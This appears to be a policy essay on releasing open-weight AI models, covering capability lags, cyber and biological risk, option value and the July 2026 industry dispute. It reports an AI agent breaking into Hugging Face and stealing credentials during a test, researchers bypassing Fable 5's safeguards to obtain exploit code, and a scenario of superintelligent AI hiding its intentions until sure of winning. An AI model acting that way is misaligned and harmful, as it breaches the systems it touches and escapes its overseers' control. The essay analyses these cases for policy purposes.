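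Other organisations have used different tests. The research group Epoch AI collects its estimates for general ability and several narrower skills in *Open-weight models*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI, its American equivalent within NIST, compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

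| Source | Date | What the tests measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, averaged since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
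| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

Some of the variation comes from the choice of task, even within a single skill. AISI gave models 70 short hacking problems and found that GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models released four months earlier. It also had them attack simulated company networks, including one that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it had fewer simulated networks than short problems.

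Open models also do relatively better on public tests than on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 sets of tests and put the gap at four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. A plausible explanation is that some developers of open models tune them to well-known tests, which raises their scores more than their general usefulness. If so, a purchaser or a safety official who relied on public scores would think an open model closer to the best than it is.

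Estimates over several years are harder to make because models eventually score near the maximum on any fixed test. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, dealt with this by setting the best result in each generation of models to 100 and scaling the others to it. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind, a much wider range than the recent measurements give.

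These figures exclude models that companies have built but not released. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the true lag longer. AISI's estimate, on the other hand, slightly overstates the lag, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. Most of the 2026 estimates still fall between three and seven months, so a company that hosts a dangerous new capability should expect an open model to match it within a year.

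### Relative and absolute danger

Newer models make an old one less dangerous only for some kinds of harm. A model that finds software flaws is dangerous while it can find flaws that defenders have missed. If defenders get better tools and use them, the old model finds fewer of these flaws. This danger depends on the difference between what attackers and defenders can do.

The danger of a model that can help someone make a biological weapon depends less on what newer models can do. If a model can guide a novice through making a deadly virus, publishing a more capable model three years later does not make the virus less deadly. The old model stays just as dangerous until people make the materials harder to obtain or find a way to protect potential victims.

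In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner draws a related distinction between policies that target the frontier, meaning the best models at the time, and policies that target a fixed level of capability. She argues that governments can keep track of the frontier because only a few organisations can afford to build the largest models. Restricting a fixed capability gets harder every year because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. She compares this to a nuclear bomb that needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would end up watching everyone with a large garden, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

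A terrorist who wants to make a known virus needs only a model that can help with that task. Such a model remains useful to the terrorist after better ones are released, and it becomes easier to run as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the best models from at most a year earlier.

### The time a lag gives defenders

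Toner calls the time lag between the best closed models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. The buffer begins when researchers can clearly foresee a dangerous capability, which may be before any company releases a model with it, and ends when the capability is widely available.

Better testing and forecasting would lengthen the buffer by letting defenders start earlier. Keeping the newest models private for a while also lengthens it, by delaying criminals' access. Toner supports such delays but opposes trying to keep a capability out of circulation indefinitely, which she thinks would fail and require intrusive surveillance.

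*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) urged governments and companies to adapt to AI's capabilities as well as try to limit them. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that restricting access relies on a single chokepoint, whereas preparation spreads defences across society. Once one capable developer publishes its model's weights, the restriction fails completely, but a hospital that has backed up its records still has the backups.

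Companies have created such buffers deliberately. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from beginning to end on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In August, less than five months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open model that could also build complete attacks.

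Z.ai arranged a much shorter buffer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards and let chosen security partners use the model. Two weeks is enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but few hospitals could replace an outdated computer system in that time.

The length of the buffer matters less than how much defenders can do before it ends. When Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in April, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. If capabilities improve twice as fast and the lag stays at four months, defenders have to prepare for twice as much change in the same time. Toner concedes that progress could be too fast for this strategy to work, and that a new technique could suddenly make already public models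 much better at hacking.

### Cyberattack

Defenders can remove a software weakness completely by correcting the code and installing the update. They can also run the same open model as the attackers and fix the weaknesses it finds. A given model should therefore become less dangerous to a given program over time, if the owners of vulnerable machines install the updates.

Some owners never do. Suppose that 95% of the machines vulnerable to a certain model's attacks belong to people who eventually update them, and that they fix a fifth of the remaining machines each month. The other 5% stay vulnerable. After *t* months, the share still open to attack is

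share(*t*) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8^*t*

| Months after release | Machines still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 54% |
| 6 | 30% |
| 12 | 12% |
| 24 | 5% |

The numbers are invented, but the formula has the same general form as the one for carbon dioxide in the air, with a part that fades and a part that doesn't. Unlike the lasting share of the gas, which chemistry determines, the lasting share of vulnerable machines depends on people, and a government could reduce it by paying for hospitals to replace old equipment.

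Attackers have the advantage in the early months. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told reporters that a gang using ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, can change its tactics within a week, while a hospital cannot. Under the assumptions above, more than half the machines would still be vulnerable three months after the release, and many open models have a stronger successor by then.

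Repairs can also help attackers, because a published correction reveals where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox web browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the browser's code, so corrections are visible before users receive them. Using only what was public at the time, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack for each of the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the model had at most 48 hours. Firefox and Google's Chrome now release updates weekly, which may be too slow.

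The experiment shows that an open model can exploit weaknesses that appear after its release, so fixing every old flaw would not make it harmless. But Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including setup, and failed against Chrome after spending a similar amount. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also relied on a second flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. They suggest that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to distribute, and then distribute them faster. Doing both would make GLM-5.3 less useful to attackers, even if no copies were deleted.

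### Biological attack

Nobody can send out an update that makes people immune to a virus. Toner's examples of preparation include checking who orders custom DNA, expanding disease monitoring, stockpiling protective equipment and developing treatments that work against many viruses. She describes them as a non-specialist's sketch and gives no timings. Buying masks takes months if factories have spare capacity. A universal flu vaccine, another of her examples, does not yet exist, and a lag of three to seven months after a dangerous model appears would be far too short to develop one.

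The biological buffer may have begun much earlier than that. OpenAI wrote in early 2025 that some of its tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and in April 2025 Toner concluded that preparations should start immediately. Open models have since improved. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and hacking tasks, though the biology tasks measure knowledge and reasoning more than success in a laboratory.

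These defences work differently from a software correction. A DNA company that checks its orders makes a weapon harder to build whichever model the customer used, and a broad treatment would also help against natural outbreaks. But if the company stops checking, the danger returns, because the open model that helped with the design is still available. The defences therefore have to be maintained for as long as copies of the model exist.

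*Open Questions On Open Weights* expresses less concern about biological attack, because most people who attempt one are bad at it. In Wikipedia's list of non-state incidents, the median death toll is zero. Alexander also expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, which would give governments a small attack to react to first.

The median is a poor guide to this risk because it doesn't reflect how bad the worst cases are. If 99 attacks killed nobody and one killed 10,000 people, the median would be zero and the average would be 100. Alexander also acknowledges that attempts are so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between the small improvement and the large one. The record of failure is decent evidence that knowledge has not been the only obstacle, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if a model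 helped with the practical steps at which earlier attackers failed.

A developer deciding whether to release a model can reasonably expect its hacking danger to shrink if defenders act, but has no similar reason to expect its biological danger to shrink within the time that a lag provides.

### How small increments add up

A model can be dangerous in absolute terms and still carry little marginal risk, which is the risk its release adds to what already exists. If five open models can each help someone make the same virus, publishing a sixth that can do the same adds almost no risk, although the danger from the first five remains. Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single release decision, because using it avoids blaming a developer for dangers that already existed.

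The trouble is that every release changes what already exists. Suppose the chance of a certain kind of disaster is 1% a year, and ten companies publish models one after another. Each release adds 0.2 percentage points, and each company compares its model only with the one before. A regulator who considered anything below 0.25 points negligible would approve all ten:

1% + 10 × 0.2 = 3%

The annual risk has tripled from 1% to 3% without anyone making a decision that looked important. If it stayed at 3% for ten years, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%, compared with just under 10% at the original rate.

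The regulator could avoid this by comparing every model with the original 1% and setting a limit for the total. With a limit of 2%, it would approve five models and refuse the sixth, which is no worse than the first. The sixth company could reasonably call that unfair. The regulator would also have to allow for better defences. If these cut the risk by 0.1 points after each release, the total would reach 2% instead of 3%.

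Competition makes marginal risk even harder to assess. Suppose two companies are about to publish equally capable models in the same week. Either model alone would raise the annual risk from 1% to 1.2%, and the second would add nothing more. Each company can truthfully say that its release makes no difference if the other goes ahead, but if both publish, the risk is 0.2 percentage points higher than if neither had.

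Carbon dioxide has the same accounting problem on a far larger scale. Going by the climate models described earlier, a power station that emits four million tonnes in a year warms the planet by about two millionths of a degree. The owners of 10,800 such stations could each say that nobody will ever notice their station's effect, but together the stations would emit about as much as the whole world does.

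But recalling a model may not help at all, whereas removing any tonne of carbon dioxide from the air helps a little. If each of the ten models can do everything the previous one could and a little more, recalling one of the first nine would leave the annual risk at 3%, while recalling the tenth would lower it to 2.8%. Recalling an early model would help only if it enabled some kind of attack that the later ones did not.

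### Benefits that last

People can also keep using a released model for good purposes. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into some of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend and stole credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to work out what the agent had done. They first tried leading hosted models, but the hosts' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a released model, on the company's own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. They also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside host.

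OpenAI later confirmed that models it was testing internally were responsible for the attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test*. Because these were not open models, the incident is no evidence that open models help attackers. It does show that a company can lose control of a model's actions without publishing its weights.

One case shows that an open model can help a defender when hosted models refuse, but it can't show how often this happens or whether open models prevent more attacks than they enable. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it has plenty of AI specialists and suitable hardware, and its business depends on open models. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, thinks that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, which Papadatos considers overstated.

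Hosts could also help such a defender without publishing weights, by checking the identity of security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them, much as Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. That would have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the stolen credentials to another company. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and recommends that defenders have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

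GLM-5.2's value to defenders will probably fade for the same reason as its value to attackers. Nobody can take it away from Hugging Face, but in a few years it may be too weak to defend against an intruder with a much better model. Other benefits depend less on which models other people use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava leaves with a small model that runs on a phone without a signal. That model will be just as useful in ten years if the crop still suffers from the same diseases.

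## Whether irreversibility is a reason to wait before releasing

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, but if it keeps them private this year, it can still publish them next year. That is a reason to wait if the developer expects to know more about the model's dangers by then. In the 1970s, economists studying forests and wild land developed a method for working out how strong such a reason is, and they later applied it to carbon dioxide.

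### Option value

*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. If the government kept the forests, it could still build the road later, but once it had built the road, it could not restore an old forest that people came to value more than the planners expected. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses the same kind of choice.

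Planners usually estimate the average benefit of each option and choose the larger. This leaves out another plan, which is to keep the forest for now and decide when its value is clearer. Suppose that the road would be worth 12, and that the forest will turn out to be worth either 0 or 20, with equal probability. A planner who has to decide today compares 12 with an average of 10 and builds the road. One who can wait will build the road if the forest is worth 0 and keep the forest if it is worth 20, for an average of 16. The extra 4 is the option value:

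option value = average of the better choice in each case − better of the two averages

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that option value is never negative, since a planner who learns something can always ignore it and act as they would have anyway. Option value also does not depend on a dislike of risk, because the planner in the example cares only about average outcomes.

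Irreversibility alone does not create option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on environmental policy, explains that there must also be uncertainty and a chance to reduce it by waiting. The chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests, which found that option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than estimating ordinary costs and benefits correctly.

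Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's statement that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which planners then weigh against the costs as usual. Arrow and Fisher never argued that people should avoid every irreversible act, and an irreversible project can still be worth starting at once if its benefits are large enough.

### Two irreversibilities in climate policy

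Option value seems to favour cutting carbon dioxide emissions early, because the gas stays in the atmosphere for a long time and scientists are still learning how much damage it will do. But Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that pollution control is also partly irreversible, which favours waiting. A power company that scraps a working machine for a cleaner one cannot get its money back if the pollution turns out to be less harmful than expected.

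According to Pindyck, the economist Charles Kolstad modelled both irreversible pollution and unrecoverable spending on pollution control. If all the spending could be recovered, faster learning was a reason to emit less at first. If some of it could not, faster learning could be a reason to emit either less or more. Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one.

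*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2001) gives an example of how close the choice between acting now and waiting can be. A policy costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable, and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year now, and in ten years that figure will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. An ordinary calculation gives adopting the policy now a net benefit of $0.5 billion. But waiting ten years, and then adopting the policy only if the damage is high, is worth $87 million more.

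That result assumes that 2% of the pollutant disappears each year. If only 1% does, acting immediately is better by $162 million. More persistent pollution strengthens the case for early action, but in this example the harm from lasting pollution had to outweigh the possible waste of $2 billion.

A country that waits to learn more about the climate usually keeps emitting carbon dioxide, which is irreversible. A developer that waits to learn more about its model, by contrast, keeps the weights private and can publish the same file later. However, it cannot recover the benefits that people would have had from an earlier release, and the delay may have other lasting effects.

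### A worked example for model weights

Suppose a new model would bring society a benefit of 10 in each of two periods if its developer published the weights, and 6 if the developer only hosted it. The model has a 5% chance of proving dangerous after the first period. If the weights are public by then, people will use them to do harm worth 100 in the second period. If they are private, the developer will withdraw the model, which will bring neither benefit nor harm in the second period.

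| Plan | First period | Second period if safe (95%) | Second period if dangerous (5%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 10 | 10 − 100 = −90 | 15 |
| Host first, then publish only if safe | 6 | 10 | 0 | 15.5 |
| Publish now, if recall were possible | 10 | 10 | 0 | 19.5 |

Hosting first is slightly better, with a net gain of 0.5. Being unable to recall the weights causes a loss of 4.5, the difference between the first and last rows. Hosting first avoids that loss but gives up 4 of benefit in the first period.

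Writing *p* for the probability of danger, *b* for the benefit of open release in each period and *h* for the harm, waiting is better when

*p*(*h* − *b*) > 4

If the harm is 100, waiting is justified when the probability of danger exceeds 4/90, or about 4.4%, and if the harm is 1,000, the threshold drops to about 0.4%. The threshold is also lower when hosted access is a better substitute for release. If hosting brought a benefit of 8 instead of 6, waiting would give up only 2, and the threshold for a harm of 100 would fall to about 2.2%.

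All these numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones to within a percentage point. The example is still useful because it shows why two people who agree that nobody can recall the weights can reach opposite conclusions. They may disagree about how likely the danger is or how much the public would lose by waiting.

### When someone else publishes anyway

Waiting prevents harm only if nobody else releases an equally dangerous model. Suppose that, in the dangerous case, there is a 50% chance that a rival does so at the start of the second period. Society then gets the benefit of 10 and the harm of 100 anyway. This lowers the expected value of waiting by 0.05 × 0.5 × 90, or 2.25, to 13.25. Publishing now is still worth 15, provided that the rival's model adds nothing to the first, so it is better than waiting. With these figures, waiting is better only if the chance of a rival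 releasing such a model is below one in nine.

This is a serious problem in practice, because open models have been only a few months behind the best hosted ones. A developer that waits a year may find that another company has already released a comparable model. But a rule that made every developer wait would lower the chance of a rival release. If it cut that chance from 50% to 10%, waiting would be worth 15.05, which would again make it the better choice by a small margin. So even if a company is right that waiting alone is pointless, that is not an argument against a common rule.

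*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists ways to get a substitute for a withheld model besides a rival's release, including stealing weights and buying access through intermediaries. A state agency or an organised criminal group may manage one of these within months, but a small hospital's security staff cannot. Withholding the model may therefore delay the hospital more than the people attacking it. Commey does not conclude that release is always better, because withholding also delays casual criminals, who have few ways to get a substitute.

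Commey also examines a compromise in which selected defenders get the model before everyone else. This succeeds only if they finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need two years on average, attackers need three months, and the public release comes after a year, the chance of success is about 11%, and even an unlimited delay would barely raise it. Commey's model starts from the assumption that defenders need about five months and attackers a little over a year. In that case, the chance with the same one-year delay is about 70%.

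Commey then compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, with an extra cost for open releases because nobody can recall them. Each policy was best in some cases:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Publish immediately, with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give the model to defenders first, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep access hosted or restricted | 18.3% |
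| Publish immediately, with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

The shares depend heavily on the range of assumptions and are not probabilities. Restricted access was best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey used narrow ranges and in 32.3% when he used wide ones. The results are stronger evidence that irreversibility alone does not settle whether to wait than they are for any particular policy.

### What hosting can reveal

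The worked example also assumes that hosting a model for one period will show whether it is dangerous. If hosting might miss the danger, waiting is worth less, for the same reason as when a rival might publish. With no rival, hosting has to reveal a dangerous model at least 89% of the time for waiting to be better than immediate release. If hosting reveals the danger 90% of the time and a rival has a 10% chance of publishing, waiting is worth about 14.6, which is less than immediate release, although waiting would still be better with either problem alone.

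A company that hosts a model can see from its logs which tricks get past the safeguards and whether anyone is using the model to break into computers. But it can't see what people could do without the safeguards, and careful criminals may avoid a service that keeps records. Rare kinds of misuse may take years to appear. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro for only about two weeks before publishing the weights, which is long enough to find common faults but not much else.

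Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that people can get without a project from information that only the project can provide. An oil company may have to drill a well to find out whether there is oil, but biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. If only the irreversible act can provide the information, the case for doing at least some of it becomes stronger.

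A developer can discover only some of a model's dangers before releasing it. It can privately measure the model's hacking skill, and remove the refusals from its own copy to see what an attacker would get, but it cannot find out what thousands of strangers will invent once they have the weights. It also cannot publish a tenth of the weights as a trial, the way an oil company can drill one exploratory well, because the fragment would be useless. The nearest equivalent is to publish a smaller model, which may lack the abilities that would make the larger one dangerous.

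In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans applied this distinction to the adoption of AI in general. He found that if society can discover harms only by using AI, and can stop using it when they appear, it should adopt AI faster than if there were nothing to learn. If it cannot stop, a society that expects AI to be beneficial should be more cautious, because it can expand use later if the evidence is favorable, but a pessimistic one may gain from a limited trial that it would otherwise have refused.

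Hosted access is closest to Gans's reversible case, because the developer can watch for problems and withdraw the model. His result therefore suggests offering a new model widely through a hosted service before deciding whether to publish the weights. Keeping the model inside the company would also avoid the irreversible step, but the developer would learn less about how people use it.

### Lasting costs of holding back

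The case for waiting is weaker if withholding weights also has irreversible effects. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, made the best-known version of this objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to proposals to license the most capable models. He argued that companies with the full weights have a great advantage over people who can use only a restricted service, and that they can use their models to build better ones, so the gap could keep growing until a few companies were more powerful than any state. He warned that the effects of such rules might be "impossible to undo".

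In the worked example, waiting is better than publishing now by only 0.5. A 1% chance that the delay would lead to a permanent concentration of power, with a loss to society of 60, would lower the value of waiting by 0.6 and make publishing now the better choice. Someone who shares Howard's fears has as much reason to invoke irreversibility as someone who fears a biological attack.

Howard's argument works better against permanent restrictions than against a delay of a few months. A company that hosts a model until testing is finished gives up exclusive control when it publishes the weights. Other companies can also catch up, as developers of open models have repeatedly done. But a temporary delay could become permanent if the company wants to keep the profits or the government wants to keep the control. Howard's argument is also weaker if only a few models are restricted and people can freely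 download slightly less capable ones.

Timing can matter even without a concentration of power. The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that delaying an action can gradually reduce its benefits and sometimes means missing the best moment for it. If a model could help researchers during an epidemic, publishing it a year later would not make up for the lost year. But waiting can be worthwhile even if the developer learns nothing, because defenders may use the time to make the eventual release safer.

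### The dispute of July 2026

These disagreements became public in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that the model had surprised Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American systems at a fraction of their cost, and that the Trump administration was considering action against open models. On 24 July, a large group of companies published a letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026, available from Microsoft). Google and OpenAI at first abstained but signed over the following weekend. Anthropic did not sign.

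The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still oppose prohibition, because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use and because more people can look for faults in a model whose weights are public. They add that closed models also fail, and that relying on a few of them makes each failure more damaging. They ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

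The last request conflicts with the reasoning behind option value. If a government has to wait for demonstrated harm from an open model, it can act only once nobody can recall the model. This may still be the right policy if the expected harm is small or if delaying release would forgo large benefits, but the signatories do not estimate either, or say when a restriction would stop being premature.

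Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the criminals misusing them. Instead, he wanted tighter controls on chips, action against companies that copy the abilities of others' models on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

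Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, but doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he thought a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if everything went well. He wanted tests to settle such questions before release, but acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement.

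Both sides had commercial interests. Anthropic sells hosted access and would face less competition if the government banned open models, as Amodei admitted. According to Axios, the White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Many signatories sell chips or computing services that people need to run open models. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they do not show which side is right.

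The two positions are closer than the public argument suggested, because neither side wanted to ban all open weights and neither disputed that release is irreversible. They differed mainly about when a government should act. Amodei wanted it to look for danger before publication, while the signatories wanted it to respond to harm after it occurred. Amodei did not say what should happen to an open model that fails its tests. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander complained that Anthropic had not said what it would want once open models had dangerous hacking skills, which he said the industry expected within a year. The following month, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which can build complete cyberattacks.

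### Acting after the first disaster

Alexander accepts that open weights will probably have to end eventually, but would wait for a first, limited disaster before trying to restrict them. He argues that the public hates to pay for protection against a future threat but rushes to pay once it strikes, as it did after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. In his view, people who campaign for early restrictions would use up their influence and probably lose anyway, so they should do so only if waiting for the first disaster would be too late.

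Alexander thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets that condition, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. He thinks criminal hacking doesn't, because although criminals might do billions of dollars of damage, he is confident that governments would ban open models long before the internet collapsed. He also expects a ban after even a small AI-assisted biological attack. He admits that attempts at such attacks may be too rare to provide a warning in time, but he predicts that AI will make them more frequent as well as more deadly, and that the hacking alone will get people's attention.

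In this argument, he doesn't consider whether a later ban could remove weights that are already public. A ban could stop new releases in the countries that adopted it and make hubs and hosting companies there take down old models, but it could not delete private copies, including copies of the model used in the disaster. Leaving those copies in circulation may be tolerable for hacking, where defenders can fix the flaws, but much less so for biology.

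A ban would also take time, because someone has to misuse the model, investigators have to trace the attack to it, and a government has to pass a law. Between June and November 2026, four Chinese open models led in hacking or challenged for the lead. If the first disaster involved a year-old model, several stronger ones could already be public when the ban took effect, and the ban would leave all of them in circulation. A small first disaster is therefore weak evidence that the models already released pose little danger.

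In terms of the worked example, Alexander is betting that the first dangerous model will do modest harm. With a 5% chance of danger, waiting before release is worthwhile only if the harm exceeds 90, so his plan is better if the first disaster causes a harm of 30 and no more follows. But the calculation has to include everything people do with the model afterwards. If the model caused a harm of 20 a year for ten years, the total would be 200, and waiting would have been much better.

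Alexander's political judgement could still be correct. If early restrictions have no chance of passing, campaigning for them achieves nothing, however sensible they are. But he is mostly discussing bans, and milder measures may be more likely to pass. In July, Amodei said that support for mandatory testing was close to a consensus and that the Trump administration had moved in that direction.

### A test for blocking a release

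Dries Buytaert, the Drupal founder who supports open weights, would let governments block a release only in exceptional cases. *Responsibility follows control* sets out two questions, and a government should have clear evidence that the answer to both is yes:

1. Would releasing the model make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people already have?
2. Would blocking the release meaningfully reduce that danger, instead of moving it to another country or another way of distributing models?

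Buytaert uses "catastrophic harm" to mean mass casualties or something comparable, so ordinary fraud would not count. A government would also have to conclude that product safeguards and rules about product use could not prevent the danger in time.

The questions match the main parts of the worked example. The first is about how likely the harm is and how much the release adds to it, and the second is about what rivals will do. The test would therefore prevent pointless bans, such as banning a model when an equivalent is already public.

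The demand for clear evidence is harder to reconcile with option value. In the example, waiting was worthwhile even though there was a 95% chance that the model was safe, so no government could have had clear evidence of danger. Buytaert's standard suits a permanent ban, which has large downsides and is hard to reverse politically. A short delay to finish testing has much smaller downsides and should require weaker evidence. If a delay also required clear evidence, governments would have to allow the release of the models whose dangers they understood least.

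### Testing first and releasing in stages

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that developers should decide each release by weighing its benefits against its drawbacks, rather than commit to openness in advance. It also calls for thorough testing and an independent evaluation before anyone publishes a model suspected of being able to help create weapons of mass destruction.

Testing can be better than simply waiting because it need not delay safe models for long. If a quick test before release caught half of all dangerous models, and the developer abandoned any model that failed, testing and then publishing would be worth 17 in the worked example, before subtracting the cost of the test. Publishing untested would be worth 15, and hosting first would be worth 15.5. If the test also wrongly failed 10% of safe models, the developer would abandon those too, and the value of testing would fall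 to 15.1, barely more than publishing untested and less than hosting first.

Testing is also less vulnerable to competition than hosting first, because the developer loses nothing on a safe model that passes. With a 50% chance of a rival release in the dangerous case, the test without false alarms would still be worth about 15.9, more than publishing immediately, while hosting first would be worth only 13.25. A testing requirement for all developers is therefore easier to defend than a delay for all developers, as long as the tests are reasonably accurate and fast.

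The idea of delaying some releases while testing continues predates the 2026 dispute. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with a small version. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, recommended the same approach for later models. They argued that some would be too risky to publish, "at least initially", but might become safe as society grew more resilient and safeguards improved. Before release, developers would consider how outsiders might fine-tune a model for misuse, and could give researchers and auditors special access.

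*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses an economic model to argue that when society can learn about a new technology's risks over time, it should adopt the technology gradually. A developer can do this with hosted access by admitting more customers each month. Publishing the weights makes the model available to everyone at once, however gradual the earlier steps were. A developer that has seen no problems among 1,000 approved users still has to guess how everyone else will use the model.

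A staged release also needs a rule for when the next stage begins. Without one, a developer can keep postponing publication, which is what Howard fears, or cut the tests short when a competitor announces a new model. The developer could state at the start which tests the model must pass and when it will review the decision, so that outsiders can tell whether it is delaying to learn more or only to protect its sales.

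## Whether release differs in degree or in kind from other AI decisions

A developer can compare the expected benefits and harms of publication and hosted access in the same calculation, as in the worked example of waiting. This treats the impossibility of recall as one disadvantage among others. Some people think publication belongs in its own category, with rules that would make no sense for other decisions about AI. They would be right if publication had a property that other AI decisions lack entirely, rather than one they have to a lesser degree.

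In criminal punishment, for example, twenty years in prison differs in degree from ten, but an execution differs in kind from both, because a court that discovers a mistake can free a prisoner only if he or she is still alive. The court cannot give back the years already served, so a prison sentence is also partly irreversible. A lasting loss is therefore not enough to make a difference in kind.

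### The suspension of Fable 5 and the release of GLM-5.2

Two models that came out a week apart in June 2026 show the contrast between hosting a model and publishing its weights. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a hosted model. It also gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic received a government order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, timed the cutoff with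 a script that greeted the model about once a minute. The greetings stopped working at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

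Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on 13 June, the day after Anthropic's shutdown, and published the weights on 16 June. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes a 1.51-terabyte download under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change the files. A day after publication, nine companies were running the model for customers. SemiAnalysis reports that Z.ai promised "no regional limits".

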